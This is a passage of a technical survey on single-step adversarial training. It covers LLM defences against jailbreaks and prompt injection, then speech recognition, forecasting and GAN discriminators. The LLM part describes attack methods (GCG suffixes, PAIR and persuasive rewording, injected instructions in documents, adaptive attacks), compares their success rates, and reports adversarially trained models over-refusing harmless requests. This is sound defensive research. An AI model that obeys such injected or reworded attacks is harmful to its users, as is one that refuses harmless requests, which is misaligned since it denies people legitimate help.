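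The original model receives the clean request because perturbing its input too made training unstable. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for the same choice in a defence against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. An undefended model tends to obey the injected text, so training the new model to stay close to that response preserves the weakness. The attacks in *SecPO* are text rather than perturbed embeddings. Giving the original model the clean input during training lowered attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

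### What the method takes from FGSM

CAT and CAPO perturb the embeddings with FGSM's sign step, but they take ten small steps instead of one and move towards a particular harmful answer rather than away from the correct one. CAT also computes the clean term of its loss on unrelated requests, whereas Goodfellow's mixed loss uses clean copies of the perturbed inputs.

CAT also sets a different limit on the perturbation. It combines the sign step with a maximum L2 norm, ε, for each token's perturbation, usually 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. In an embedding with 2,048 entries, a sign step of ε per entry would be about 45 times too long. Scaled down to the limit, the step raises the linearised loss about 80% as much as an L2 gradient step would, if the gradient's entries are Gaussian.

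Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. GCG is an automated search for text to add to a request, and PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request. MT-Bench rates chat answers out of 10.

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
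| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |

The perturbations were essential. Training with CAPO's loss but no perturbation changed GCG's success by only one request in 40, a decrease on Gemma-2B and an increase on Phi-3-Mini. In the BERT experiments, by contrast, a method without perturbations gave much of the protection.

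Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B with CAPO using a single attack step as large as the perturbation limit allowed. GCG then succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training, a difference of four requests. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks dropped slightly more, by 2.5 points instead of 1.4 on MMLU and by 4.6 instead of 2.6 on ARC-Easy. By their way of counting passes, using one step would cut CAPO's computation to a quarter. It would cut CAT's only to about half, because CAT spends much of its time on ordinary requests.

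This result is encouraging for single-step training, but it covers only one small model and one text attack. The paper does not report a multi-step attack on the one-step model's embeddings, so catastrophic overfitting remains possible.

### A theory from in-context learning

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against changed text. They use a linear transformer with one attention layer and no softmax.

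Its prompt is a list of N worked examples instead of text. Each example pairs a vector x with the number w·x, and the model must predict the number for one further vector. The rule w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. During training, the attacker can move each example's embedding by up to ε in L2 norm. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M example vectors themselves, each by up to ρ. The theorem limits the error under the second attack after training against the first:

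error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If σ_min is 1 and everything else stays fixed, an ε of 0.5 reduces the first term by 6%, an ε of 1 halves it, and an ε of 2 reduces it by 94%.

In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, adversarial training protects the model by shrinking its predictions. If x is a single number with variance 1, the prompt has many examples, and the embedding multiplies x by s, the model predicts the correct answer multiplied by s²/(s² + ε²). At ε = s, an attacker who alters the examples moves the prediction only half as far as without adversarial training, but clean predictions are also only half their correct size. At very large ε, the model predicts almost zero whatever the prompt contains, much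 as a chat model could become safe by refusing everything. The bound does not show this loss of accuracy separately because it is included in the O(1) term.

Under the formula, the model can also make ε relatively small by increasing s. The theorem takes the trained embedding matrix as given, so it does not rule this out. It also assumes a special weight initialization, an embedding with no more dimensions than the input, and a training loss that upper-bounds the real one. In a language model, replacing a word typically moves its embedding much further than ε. The theory therefore makes it plausible that protection carries over from embeddings to inputs, but it can't predict how much protection a chat model will get.

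Because the bound favours singular values that are neither very large nor very small, Fu and Wang add a penalty on the spread of these values. They tested it on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured usefulness by win rate, the share of answers that a judge model rates above an older model's, adjusted for length. With the penalty, Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1%, compared with 36.7% for CAT, although attacks succeeded slightly more often. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. These comparisons can't isolate the penalty's effect, because the runs with the penalty also weighted the loss on harmful requests at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect.

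### Giving more weight to harder requests

CAT averages the loss over harmful requests, so a few that still get harmful answers can have little influence among many that the model already refuses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which replaces the average with

λr + (λ + κ) · log( average of exp( Lᵢ / (λ + κ) ) )

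Here Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on request i, r limits how far the weighting can move from equal weights, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The program either learns λ along with the model or recomputes it for each batch by minimising the expression.

Each request's influence on the update is proportional to exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)). If four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hardest gets 71% of the weight when λ + κ is 1, and 29%, close to an equal share, when λ + κ is 10. WARDEN doesn't change the perturbations, so it still takes ten gradient steps when added to CAT or CAPO.

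The attack success rates below are averages over plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and two automated attacks, one of them GCG.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base | λ learned | λ recomputed | Harmless requests answered, base | λ learned | λ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
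| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

WARDEN changed MMLU scores by less than two points in every row. It worked most clearly on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where the attack success rate fell by more than half with little loss of usefulness. Excessive refusal was worse in Zephyr-7B with CAPO than in Llama-3-8B, which Zhang and colleagues single out as the main case. Zephyr-7B with CAPO answered 19 of 40 harmless requests when λ was recomputed, compared with 39 before, so part of its added robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse.

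Differences between training runs also make the smaller gains uncertain. The publicly released CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 1.25% and answered 85% of harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it with public code, the figures were 6.25% and 100%. The 5-point difference in attack success is as large as most of WARDEN's gains over CAT.

### Refusal of harmless requests

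Over-refusal is a loss of clean performance that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat format, which can hide a tendency to refuse in conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, the CAT version 217 and the R2D2 version 308.

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger drop in helpfulness on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The released CAT version of Zephyr-7B answered 97.5% of simple harmless requests, and its MMLU score was only 1.4 points below the original's. But it scored 50.8% on XSTest, compared with 98.8% for the original. In Fu and Wang's evaluation, CAT also reduced the win rate of Mistral-7B from 91.0% to 15.8% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 91.1% to 77.1%.

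One cause is that the harmful training requests are mostly direct commands, so the R2D2 model partly learned to refuse that phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused harmless commands in the same style, yet answered both harmless and harmful requests that were phrased more politely.

The choice of training target may also matter. Chen and colleagues train their model to carry out the user's original task and ignore the injected instructions, so the target output is a useful answer instead of a refusal. They report no noticeable drop in performance on nine benchmarks. This kind of target isn't available when the user's own request is harmful.

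### Attacks unlike those used in training

Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that robustness to perturbed embeddings extends to attacks in text. Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under the two kinds of attack, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that it rests on only four data points. Their results against the PAIR attack are also mixed, since CAT barely helped Mistral-7B and did not help Phi-3-Mini.

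Dékány and colleagues argue that embedding perturbations alone leave large gaps. They compared CAT with training on reworded requests and with their own method, MixAT, which applies CAT's kind of perturbation to the embeddings of both plain and reworded requests. The rewordings used in training came from PAP, which rephrases requests with persuasive arguments. The figures are for Zephyr-7B.

| Training | GCG success | PAP success | PAIR success | At least one of seven attacks | XSTest score |
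|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT, released model | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings only | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |

CAT protects well against added text but poorly against rewording, while training on rewordings does the reverse. The fifth column gives the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. The seven attacks succeed against CAT on an average of 20% of requests, but they succeed on different requests, so an attacker who can try them all succeeds on 70%. MixAT does much better, although its zeros against PAP and PAIR are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks, because it was trained on rewordings.

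The two groups also report opposite rankings for the same attack. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr-7B with CAT and 60% against the R2D2 version, while Dékány and colleagues report 42.5% and 7.5%. Differences this large probably come from how each group ran the attack, so comparing success rates across papers is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues did not test PAIR or PAP, so WARDEN's low averages don't cover the attacks that worked best against CAT here.

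Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence against prompt injection trained on simple, fixed text attacks. Its developers reported single-digit success rates for fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. After Chen and colleagues trained a model on attacks optimised against it, the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. This improvement came from stronger text attacks and a new loss, so it doesn't show that stronger embedding perturbations would do the same.

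## Speech recognition and forecasting, where the sequence is continuous

Audio samples and sensor readings are already real numbers, so the FGSM step can change the input itself instead of an embedding. An attacker could submit the result, which removes the main objection to perturbing text embeddings. Adding a faint hiss to a recording doesn't change what the speaker said, so the transcript is still correct. In forecasting, however, changing a past reading may change what happens next, so the original target may no longer be correct.

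### Where to take the step, and in what units

One option for a speech recogniser is to perturb the waveform, whose samples usually lie between −1 and 1. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests a multi-step attack on the waveform with ε from 0.001 to 0.02. A sign step moves every sample by the full ε, in silence as well as in speech. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a step of 0.02 adds noise only 14 decibels quieter than the speech.

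The training studies below instead perturb features computed from the waveform. The recogniser cuts the recording into short frames and typically takes the logarithm of the energy in each of 40 frequency bands. Adding 0.3 to a natural logarithm multiplies the energy by 1.35. If the recogniser first divides each band's log energies by their standard deviation, and that is 3, adding 0.3 multiplies the energy by 2.46. Readers therefore need to know the normalisation to judge how much an ε of 0.3 on features changes the loudness.

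Perturbed features may not match any recording. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing the features loses information, so one can't simply convert them back to audio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* uses a vocoder, which synthesises sound from features, in its attack and reports better sound quality than attacks on the waveform. Perturbing features is therefore closer to a real attack than it was in 2020.

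In forecasting, the FGSM step changes past values of the series, and normalisation can be just as misleading. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, scaled household electricity data to the range 0 to 1 and hard-disk sensor data to 0 to 255. They used ε from 0.05 to 0.25 for electricity and from 3 to 11 for disks, so the disk perturbations were smaller relative to the range, at 1% to 4% compared with 5% to 25%. They call the disk model inherently robust to small ε because a step of 0.2 raised its error by less than 4%, but that step is less than 0.1% of the range.

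Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, avoid the problem by dividing each change by the value it alters:

‖δ‖ₓ = √( Σ (δᵢ / xᵢ)² )

An ε of 0.016 then allows a change of 1.6% to one share price or 0.16% to each of 100 prices, in any currency. This norm doesn't work for series that contain zeros. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies ε by the variance of the series, so the relative size of the allowed change still depends on the units. If the standard deviation is 2 kilowatts and ε is 0.1, the formula allows a change of 0.2 standard deviations, but it allows 200 for the same data in watts. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation instead would avoid this.

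### FGSM inside each minibatch

*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) used FGSM to make a speech recogniser more robust to ordinary noise and unfamiliar microphones, rather than to attacks. Its convolutional network classifies each 11-frame window as one of about 2,000 senones, small units of speech sound. An earlier alignment step supplies the correct senone for each frame.

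For each minibatch, the program updates the weights on the original features, computes the FGSM step, and updates the weights again on the perturbed features with the original labels. In this algorithm ε is the perturbation size, although the paper calls it the "adversarial weight", and the adversarial loss has no weight of its own. Two equal updates in succession act roughly like one update on the mixed loss with α = 0.5 and a doubled learning rate.

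The Aurora-4 dataset contains newspaper sentences read aloud. Some of its 7,138 training utterances have added noise or were recorded on a second microphone. Sun and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 using separate development data. The table gives word error rates.

| Training | Clean | Noisy | Other microphone | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
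| FGSM | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher–student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher–student, random signs | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |
| Teacher–student, FGSM | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |

In teacher–student training, a network trained on clean recordings provides additional targets for a second network trained on noisy versions of the same recordings. FGSM improved average performance with or without a teacher, mostly through gains on the hardest test set, but made recognition of clean recordings slightly worse.

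The random-sign row is a control with the same ε and the same amount of extra data as FGSM. Random signs lowered the average by 0.22 points, compared with 1.20 for FGSM, and helped only on the hardest set. The direction of the gradient therefore mattered, as it did in Miyato and colleagues' experiments on film reviews.

On CHiME-4, which has speech from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, the best ε was 0.1. The word error rate fell from 30.55% to 28.82% on real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones. The smaller ε doesn't necessarily mean a weaker perturbation, because these experiments used a different kind of feature. Sun and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results support using FGSM to handle natural noise but don't show that it defends against adversarial examples.

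### Losses over a whole transcript

Many later recognisers are trained on a transcript of the whole recording, without a label for each frame. Kürzinger and colleagues trained a hybrid recogniser with two losses that share one encoder.

The first is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. At each frame, the network assigns a probability to every token and to a blank. An alignment is a sequence with one token or blank per frame, and merging its repeats and then deleting its blanks gives the transcript. With three frames, the transcript "ab" has five alignments, where – is the blank: aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all alignments that give the correct transcript.

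The other is the attention loss, the usual token-by-token loss under teacher forcing. For each token, the decoder weights the encoded frames by their estimated relevance.

Both losses produce a gradient at every frame. For CTC, the gradient with respect to a token's score at one frame is

p(token at this frame) − p(token at this frame, given the transcript)

The second probability comes from the alignments that produce the transcript, each weighted by its likelihood. Frames where the two probabilities agree contribute almost nothing to the gradient. In the attention loss, each token's gradient goes mainly to the frames that the decoder weighted heavily. The recurrent encoder then spreads both gradients to neighbouring frames.

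The usual FGSM step for a whole transcript takes the sign of the summed gradients of all tokens. Kürzinger and colleagues worried that this sum could outweigh perturbations that matter for only part of a sentence. Their moving-window method computes a separate gradient for each short run of tokens, divides it by its L1 norm, adds the results and takes the sign. For example, if two windows have gradients (8, 2) and (−1, 0) over two input features, their plain sum is (7, 2), so both features move up. After normalisation, the gradients are (0.8, 0.2) and (−1, 0), which sum to (−0.2, 0.2), so the first feature moves down. Normalisation gives every part of the sentence a similar influence, but the step no longer raises the linearised total loss as much as possible.

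On one synthetic sentence, the moving-window attack caused a character error rate of 54.3%, compared with 41.3% for an FGSM step on the CTC loss. Adding half of each step gave only 34.8%. One likely reason is that the half-steps cancel wherever their signs disagree, leaving the feature unchanged.

### Random sizes and a late start

Kürzinger and colleagues used moving-window perturbations, alone or combined with CTC, to train on more than 200 hours of recorded talks from TEDlium v2. They made four choices about when and how to perturb the features:

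- **The model's own transcript:** The attack uses the transcript that the model decodes, to prevent label leaking. The weight update still uses the correct transcript.
- **A random ε:** The program draws ε uniformly from 0 to 0.3 to avoid overfitting to one perturbation size.
- **A late start:** The first five of ten epochs use only ordinary speech. The paper gives no specific reason, but an untrained recogniser would decode nonsense, and a gradient based on that would be a poor guide.
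- **A low probability:** After that, each minibatch has a 5% chance of gaining a perturbed copy. This keeps the extra cost low and means that only about 2.5% of all batches include one.

The word error rates below come from decoding with both parts of the recogniser and no separate language model. The attack is the attention-based moving-window step.

| Model | Ordinary test set | Under attack | White noise, 30 dB | White noise, 5 dB |
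|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 18.6% | 89.9% | 21.3% | 68.3% |
| Attention perturbations | 16.9% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 65.0% |
| Attention and CTC perturbations | 16.5% | 58.6% | 18.7% | 65.8% |

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the perturbations. The baseline has 50 million parameters and the adversarially trained models have 14 million, and there is no 14-million-parameter model with ordinary training for comparison. Since so few batches were perturbed, differences in architecture or training could explain much of the gain on ordinary speech. The gains on speech with white noise are only slightly larger than the gain on the ordinary test set, so they are weak evidence of noise resistance.

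The difference under attack is much larger, but the attack takes a single step and closely resembles the one used in training. The experiment also doesn't vary the four choices separately, so it can't show whether random ε or the late start helped.

Some newer speech work uses alternatives to single-step training. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) trains a spoken-letter recogniser against PGD. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) changes the numerical precision at which a recogniser runs, because perturbations optimised for one precision often work less well at another.

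### How a change travels through a forecast

An autoregressive probabilistic forecaster such as DeepAR predicts a distribution for the next value, often a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It draws a value from that distribution, uses it as the next input, and repeats. A change in the history can therefore affect a much later forecast through every forecast in between.

If each forecast is *a* times the previous value, a change of δ in the last observation changes the forecast *h* steps ahead by *a*ʰδ. After ten steps, the effect is 0.35δ if *a* = 0.9 and 2.6δ if *a* = 1.1. In a neural network, the multiplier varies from step to step, so the effect of an early change can fade at first and grow later.

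Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked a model that forecasts the next 24 hourly electricity readings from the previous 168, trying to halve the forecast for hour 18. The altered forecast often stayed close to the original for the first few hours and then fell well below it. At ε = 1, which allows a 7.7% change in every reading, about 70% of the attacked forecasts were at least 20% too low.

To find these perturbations, they write each random draw as μ + ση, where η is standard Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on the input, so the gradient can pass from hour 18 back through all the earlier draws. Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, so in the simple example, changing the last observation would affect only the next forecast. An FGSM step on the teacher-forced loss therefore can't account for how an error will build up during free forecasting.

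Probabilistic models can also reduce their adversarial loss by predicting wider distributions. Apart from a constant, the Gaussian loss is log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). If a perturbation causes an error of 2, raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.19. For an accurate forecast, the same change raises the loss from 0 to 0.69. Adversarial training could therefore produce wide, uninformative forecasts, which a measure of point error alone can miss.

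### When the correct forecast changes

Adversarial training usually keeps the original future values as the target for a perturbed history. This makes sense if someone has tampered with a meter reading, because actual electricity use hasn't changed, but it is wrong if the reading is accurate and consumption rose.

The stock-market example of Dang-Nhu and colleagues falls between these cases. They motivate it with a trader who moves prices by buying and selling, but their experiment holds the later prices fixed. Real trades would change the price history and might also change the later prices.

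Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, specify how the forecast should respond to each kind of input change. It should stay the same after a small tampering and shift along by one time step when a new observation arrives. They test the second case by appending a false observation between a tenth and ten times the true value, then measuring how closely the new forecast agrees with the old one. This measure also penalises useful updates, since a model that ignored all new observations would get a perfect score.

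Training on perturbed histories can make a model underreact to real changes. Suppose the best forecast is the last reading, and readings have a standard deviation of 1. If training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the readings but keeps the original targets, the best linear forecast becomes 0.8 times the last reading, so a real rise of 1 raises the forecast by only 0.8.

Using the model's own prediction as the target, the remedy for label leaking in speech recognition, also fails for a point forecast with squared error. The error on the clean input is then zero, so the gradient is zero and the FGSM step doesn't change the input. The attack needs the true future values, a different target or a random start.

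### What forecasters have trained on

Krishan and colleagues used FGSM in training, but for LSTM networks that predict single values. They added perturbed copies of the training data at several values of ε. On the electricity data, the root-mean-square error under FGSM was 0.117 to 0.375 before this training and 0.085 after it, while the clean error stayed at 0.076. They appear to have generated the perturbed data using the original model's gradient. If so, these figures don't show how the retrained model would perform against an attack that uses its own gradient.

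Yoon and colleagues trained DeepAR on past values that were each changed by about 10% with random noise. This made the model more accurate under Dang-Nhu's attack and tended to improve its forecasts on clean data. They did not compare this method with training on gradient perturbations.

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, trained DeepVAR, a forecasting model for several related series, against a second network that learns to produce harmful perturbations. At test time, the attacker may alter other series but not the one whose forecast it targets. The table gives the quantile loss (lower is better) when the attacker may alter up to nine series.

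| Training | Traffic, clean | Traffic, attacked | Electricity, clean | Electricity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.228 | 0.464 | 0.285 | 0.828 |
| Random noise | 0.157 | 0.406 | 0.229 | 0.841 |
| Learned perturbations | 0.184 | 0.197 | 0.215 | 0.750 |

Training with learned perturbations greatly reduced the damage from attacks on traffic data but helped much less on electricity data. Against a different attack limited to about three electricity series, it did worse than ordinary training, with a loss of 0.808 compared with 0.725. Random noise was enough to improve forecasts on clean data for both datasets.

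Newer studies also use several gradient steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) first trains on clean data, then fine-tunes on inputs perturbed by gradient descent, keeping the clean targets. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) compares PGD training with random-noise training. PGD training lowered the squared error under sensor faults by 0.038 on air-quality data and 0.026 on wind-turbine data, compared with 0.018 and 0.016 for random-noise training. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so PGD's advantage is tentative, but it caused no clear loss of accuracy on clean data in either dataset.

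These experiments did not test FGSM training of autoregressive probabilistic forecasters. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that FGSM and PGD, designed mainly for images, ignore the structure of forecasting problems. For example, training usually cuts a long series into overlapping windows, and FGSM perturbs each window separately. It can therefore raise the noon reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next, so the two windows could not have come from a single altered series.

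## GAN discriminators and variational autoencoders

A GAN's generator learns about its mistakes only through the discriminator. If V is the GAN loss and φ the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

∇_φ V = (∂G(z)/∂φ)ᵀ · ∇ₓV, evaluated at x = G(z)

Every generator update in a GAN depends on the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input image, the same kind of gradient that FGSM uses. In a classifier, this gradient matters mainly to an attacker.

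With a perfect discriminator, this gradient would guide the generator well. *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) restates the known result that each update would then push a generated image towards regions where real images are more common than generated ones. In practice, a discriminator may react sharply to changes no person would notice. Its gradient then points towards those changes, and the generator learns to add faint noise instead of improving its images.

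Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, found that small FGSM perturbations can fool GAN discriminators. One discriminator classified 98% of real images as real, but only 50% after an FGSM step of 1/255. Another discriminator, with a different design, had input gradients that looked like noise on photographs of faces, while those of an adversarially trained version showed the outlines of faces.

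*Rob-GAN* (2018) had already perturbed real images before they reached the discriminator. The aim of all this work is to improve the generated images, since people don't normally attack discriminators.

### Direct Adversarial Training

Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, a paper revised in 2022, perturb both real and generated images. Their discriminator outputs a score t, and its objective, which it maximises, is the average of g₁(t) on real images plus the average of g₂(t) on generated ones. In the original GAN, g₁(t) = log σ(t) and g₂(t) = log(1 − σ(t)), where σ turns the score into a probability. Their method, Direct Adversarial Training (DAT), uses the perturbations

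δ_real = −ε · ∇ₓ | g₁(D(x)) − m_fake |

δ_fake = −ε · ∇ₓ | g₂(D(x)) − m_real |

Here m_fake is the batch average of g₁(D(x)) over generated images, and m_real is the average of g₂(D(x)) over real ones. Each step therefore changes an image to move the discriminator's output towards what is typical for the opposite kind. This target changes during training because the discriminator's outputs do. In the ideal game, the discriminator ends up outputting one half for every image, so a fixed label such as "fake" would be a poor target.

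The discriminator trains only on the perturbed images, which corresponds to α = 0 in Goodfellow's mixed loss. The generator's update uses unperturbed images.

The attack that Li and colleagues call one-step PGD uses neither a sign function nor a projection. Its step is the raw gradient times ε, so the step's length varies with the gradient and ε doesn't set a maximum perturbation size. Their usual value, ε = 1, therefore can't be compared with an FGSM step of 1/255.

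The paper's pseudocode also swaps g₁ and g₂ in the two perturbations. The swap makes no difference for a Wasserstein GAN, where g₁(t) = t and g₂(t) = −t. But in the original GAN, a real image to which the discriminator assigns a 90% probability of being real moves nine times as far under the pseudocode as under the formulas. The main experiments used a hinge loss, for which g₁ is flat above a score of 1, so the formula leaves real images with such scores unchanged, while the pseudocode still moves them. The derivation below follows the formulas, as Li and colleagues do in their analysis, but they do not specify which version produced their results.

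### From a perturbation to a gradient penalty

For a real image, write v for the gradient of g₁(D(x)) with respect to x. Let s be +1 if g₁(D(x)) is above m_fake and −1 if it is below. The perturbation is then −εsv, and a first-order expansion gives

g₁(D(x + δ)) ≈ g₁(D(x)) + v·δ = g₁(D(x)) − sε‖v‖₂²

The discriminator usually scores a real image above the average generated one, so s = +1. Training on the perturbed image then approximates training on the clean image with a penalty on the squared gradient. By the chain rule, v is g₁′(D(x)) times the gradient of the score, so the penalty discourages scores that change steeply around real images. The same calculation applies to generated images.

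When s = −1, the penalty becomes a reward for a steep score. Suppose a Wasserstein discriminator gives generated images an average score of −1. The perturbation lowers the score of a real image that starts at 2, making it harder to recognise, but raises the score of one that starts at −3, making it easier. For this second image, the perturbation lowers the discriminator's loss, so it isn't adversarial in the usual sense. Li and colleagues argue that the reward helps the discriminator recover from its mistakes.

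Other steps lead to other penalties, provided that they always make the image harder to recognise.

| Step on a real image | Approximate penalty | v = (3, 4), ε = 0.01 | v = (0.03, 0.04), ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM step | ε‖v‖₁ | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| L2 gradient step | ε‖v‖₂ | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Raw gradient step | ε‖v‖₂² | 0.25 | 0.000025 |

If the gradient shrinks by a factor of 100, the first two penalties also shrink by a factor of 100, but the raw step's penalty shrinks by a factor of 10,000. DAT therefore acts mainly where the discriminator is steep. If the program treats δ as fixed data, the weight update for the raw step matches a penalty half this size, because differentiating ‖v‖₂² produces a factor of 2 that the detached step lacks. The updates for the other two steps match their full penalties.

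An explicit gradient penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, and a detached perturbation avoids that step. Explicit penalties are still used, for example in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025). The best-known explicit penalty pushes the gradient's norm towards 1 at points between real and generated images, whereas the penalties in the table push it towards 0.

Experiments partly support the connection. Liu and colleagues added FGSM training to a Wasserstein GAN that already had a gradient penalty, and FID improved only from 37.22 to 36.62, as expected if the two methods have similar effects. But in Li and colleagues' experiments with a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10, an explicit penalty towards 0 worsened FID from 29.43 to 43.06, while DAT improved it to 25.67. They attribute the gap to DAT's ability to relax the penalty, but differences in the penalty's strength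 or the terms that the first-order expansion leaves out could also explain it.

### Image quality with DAT

Li and colleagues added DAT to three existing GANs on five datasets, using training settings that suited the original GANs. FID improved in all 15 combinations. The largest relative gains came from SSGAN, whose discriminator learns an auxiliary task that needs no labels. The table gives its FID against training and test images.

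| Dataset | Training FID, SSGAN | With DAT | Improvement | Test FID, SSGAN | With DAT | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.75 | 15.34 | 8.4% | 21.23 | 19.45 | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.43 | 19.86 | 11.5% | 27.61 | 24.67 | 10.6% |
| STL-10, photographs of objects | 39.84 | 35.64 | 10.5% | 56.56 | 52.71 | 6.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.83 | 38.98 | 4.5% | 45.79 | 44.63 | 2.5% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 23.54 | 20.43 | 13.2% | 85.10 | 82.20 | 3.4% |

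The paper's main gains of 11.5%, 10.5% and 13.2% are all measured against training images. On bedrooms, the gain against test images is similar in absolute terms but only about a quarter as large in relative terms. DAT made almost no difference to another model, InfoMaxGAN, on CIFAR-10, where training FID went from 17.71 to 17.69.

Li and colleagues varied ε from 0.2 to 3 on CIFAR-10, using SNGAN, which limits how strongly each layer of the discriminator can amplify its input. FID was best at an ε of about 0.6, and taking several gradient steps at that value improved it further, with the best result at two steps. At ε = 1, extra steps made FID worse. Each setting had only two runs, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but the results suggest that too large a total perturbation worsens FID.

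The choice of which images to perturb mattered far more.

| Images perturbed, SNGAN on CIFAR-10 | Training FID |
|---|---|
| None | 19.75 |
| Real images, discriminator update | 19.48 |
| Generated images, discriminator update | 19.64 |
| Both, discriminator update | 17.93 |
| Generated images, generator update only | 309 |
| Both in the discriminator update, generated in the generator update | 292 |

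Perturbing the generator's update ruined training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation breaking the gradient the generator depends on. The perturbation moves a generated image towards what the discriminator classifies as real, so the generator receives feedback on a different image from the one it made.

Perturbing only real or only generated images barely helped. DAT discards the clean versions of perturbed images, so a discriminator that sees perturbations in only one of the two groups might learn to recognise the perturbation itself, though the experiment doesn't test this. Adding the clean images back improved FID by at most 0.21 across three GAN losses, so the clean term that helped ImageNet classifiers seems to matter little here.

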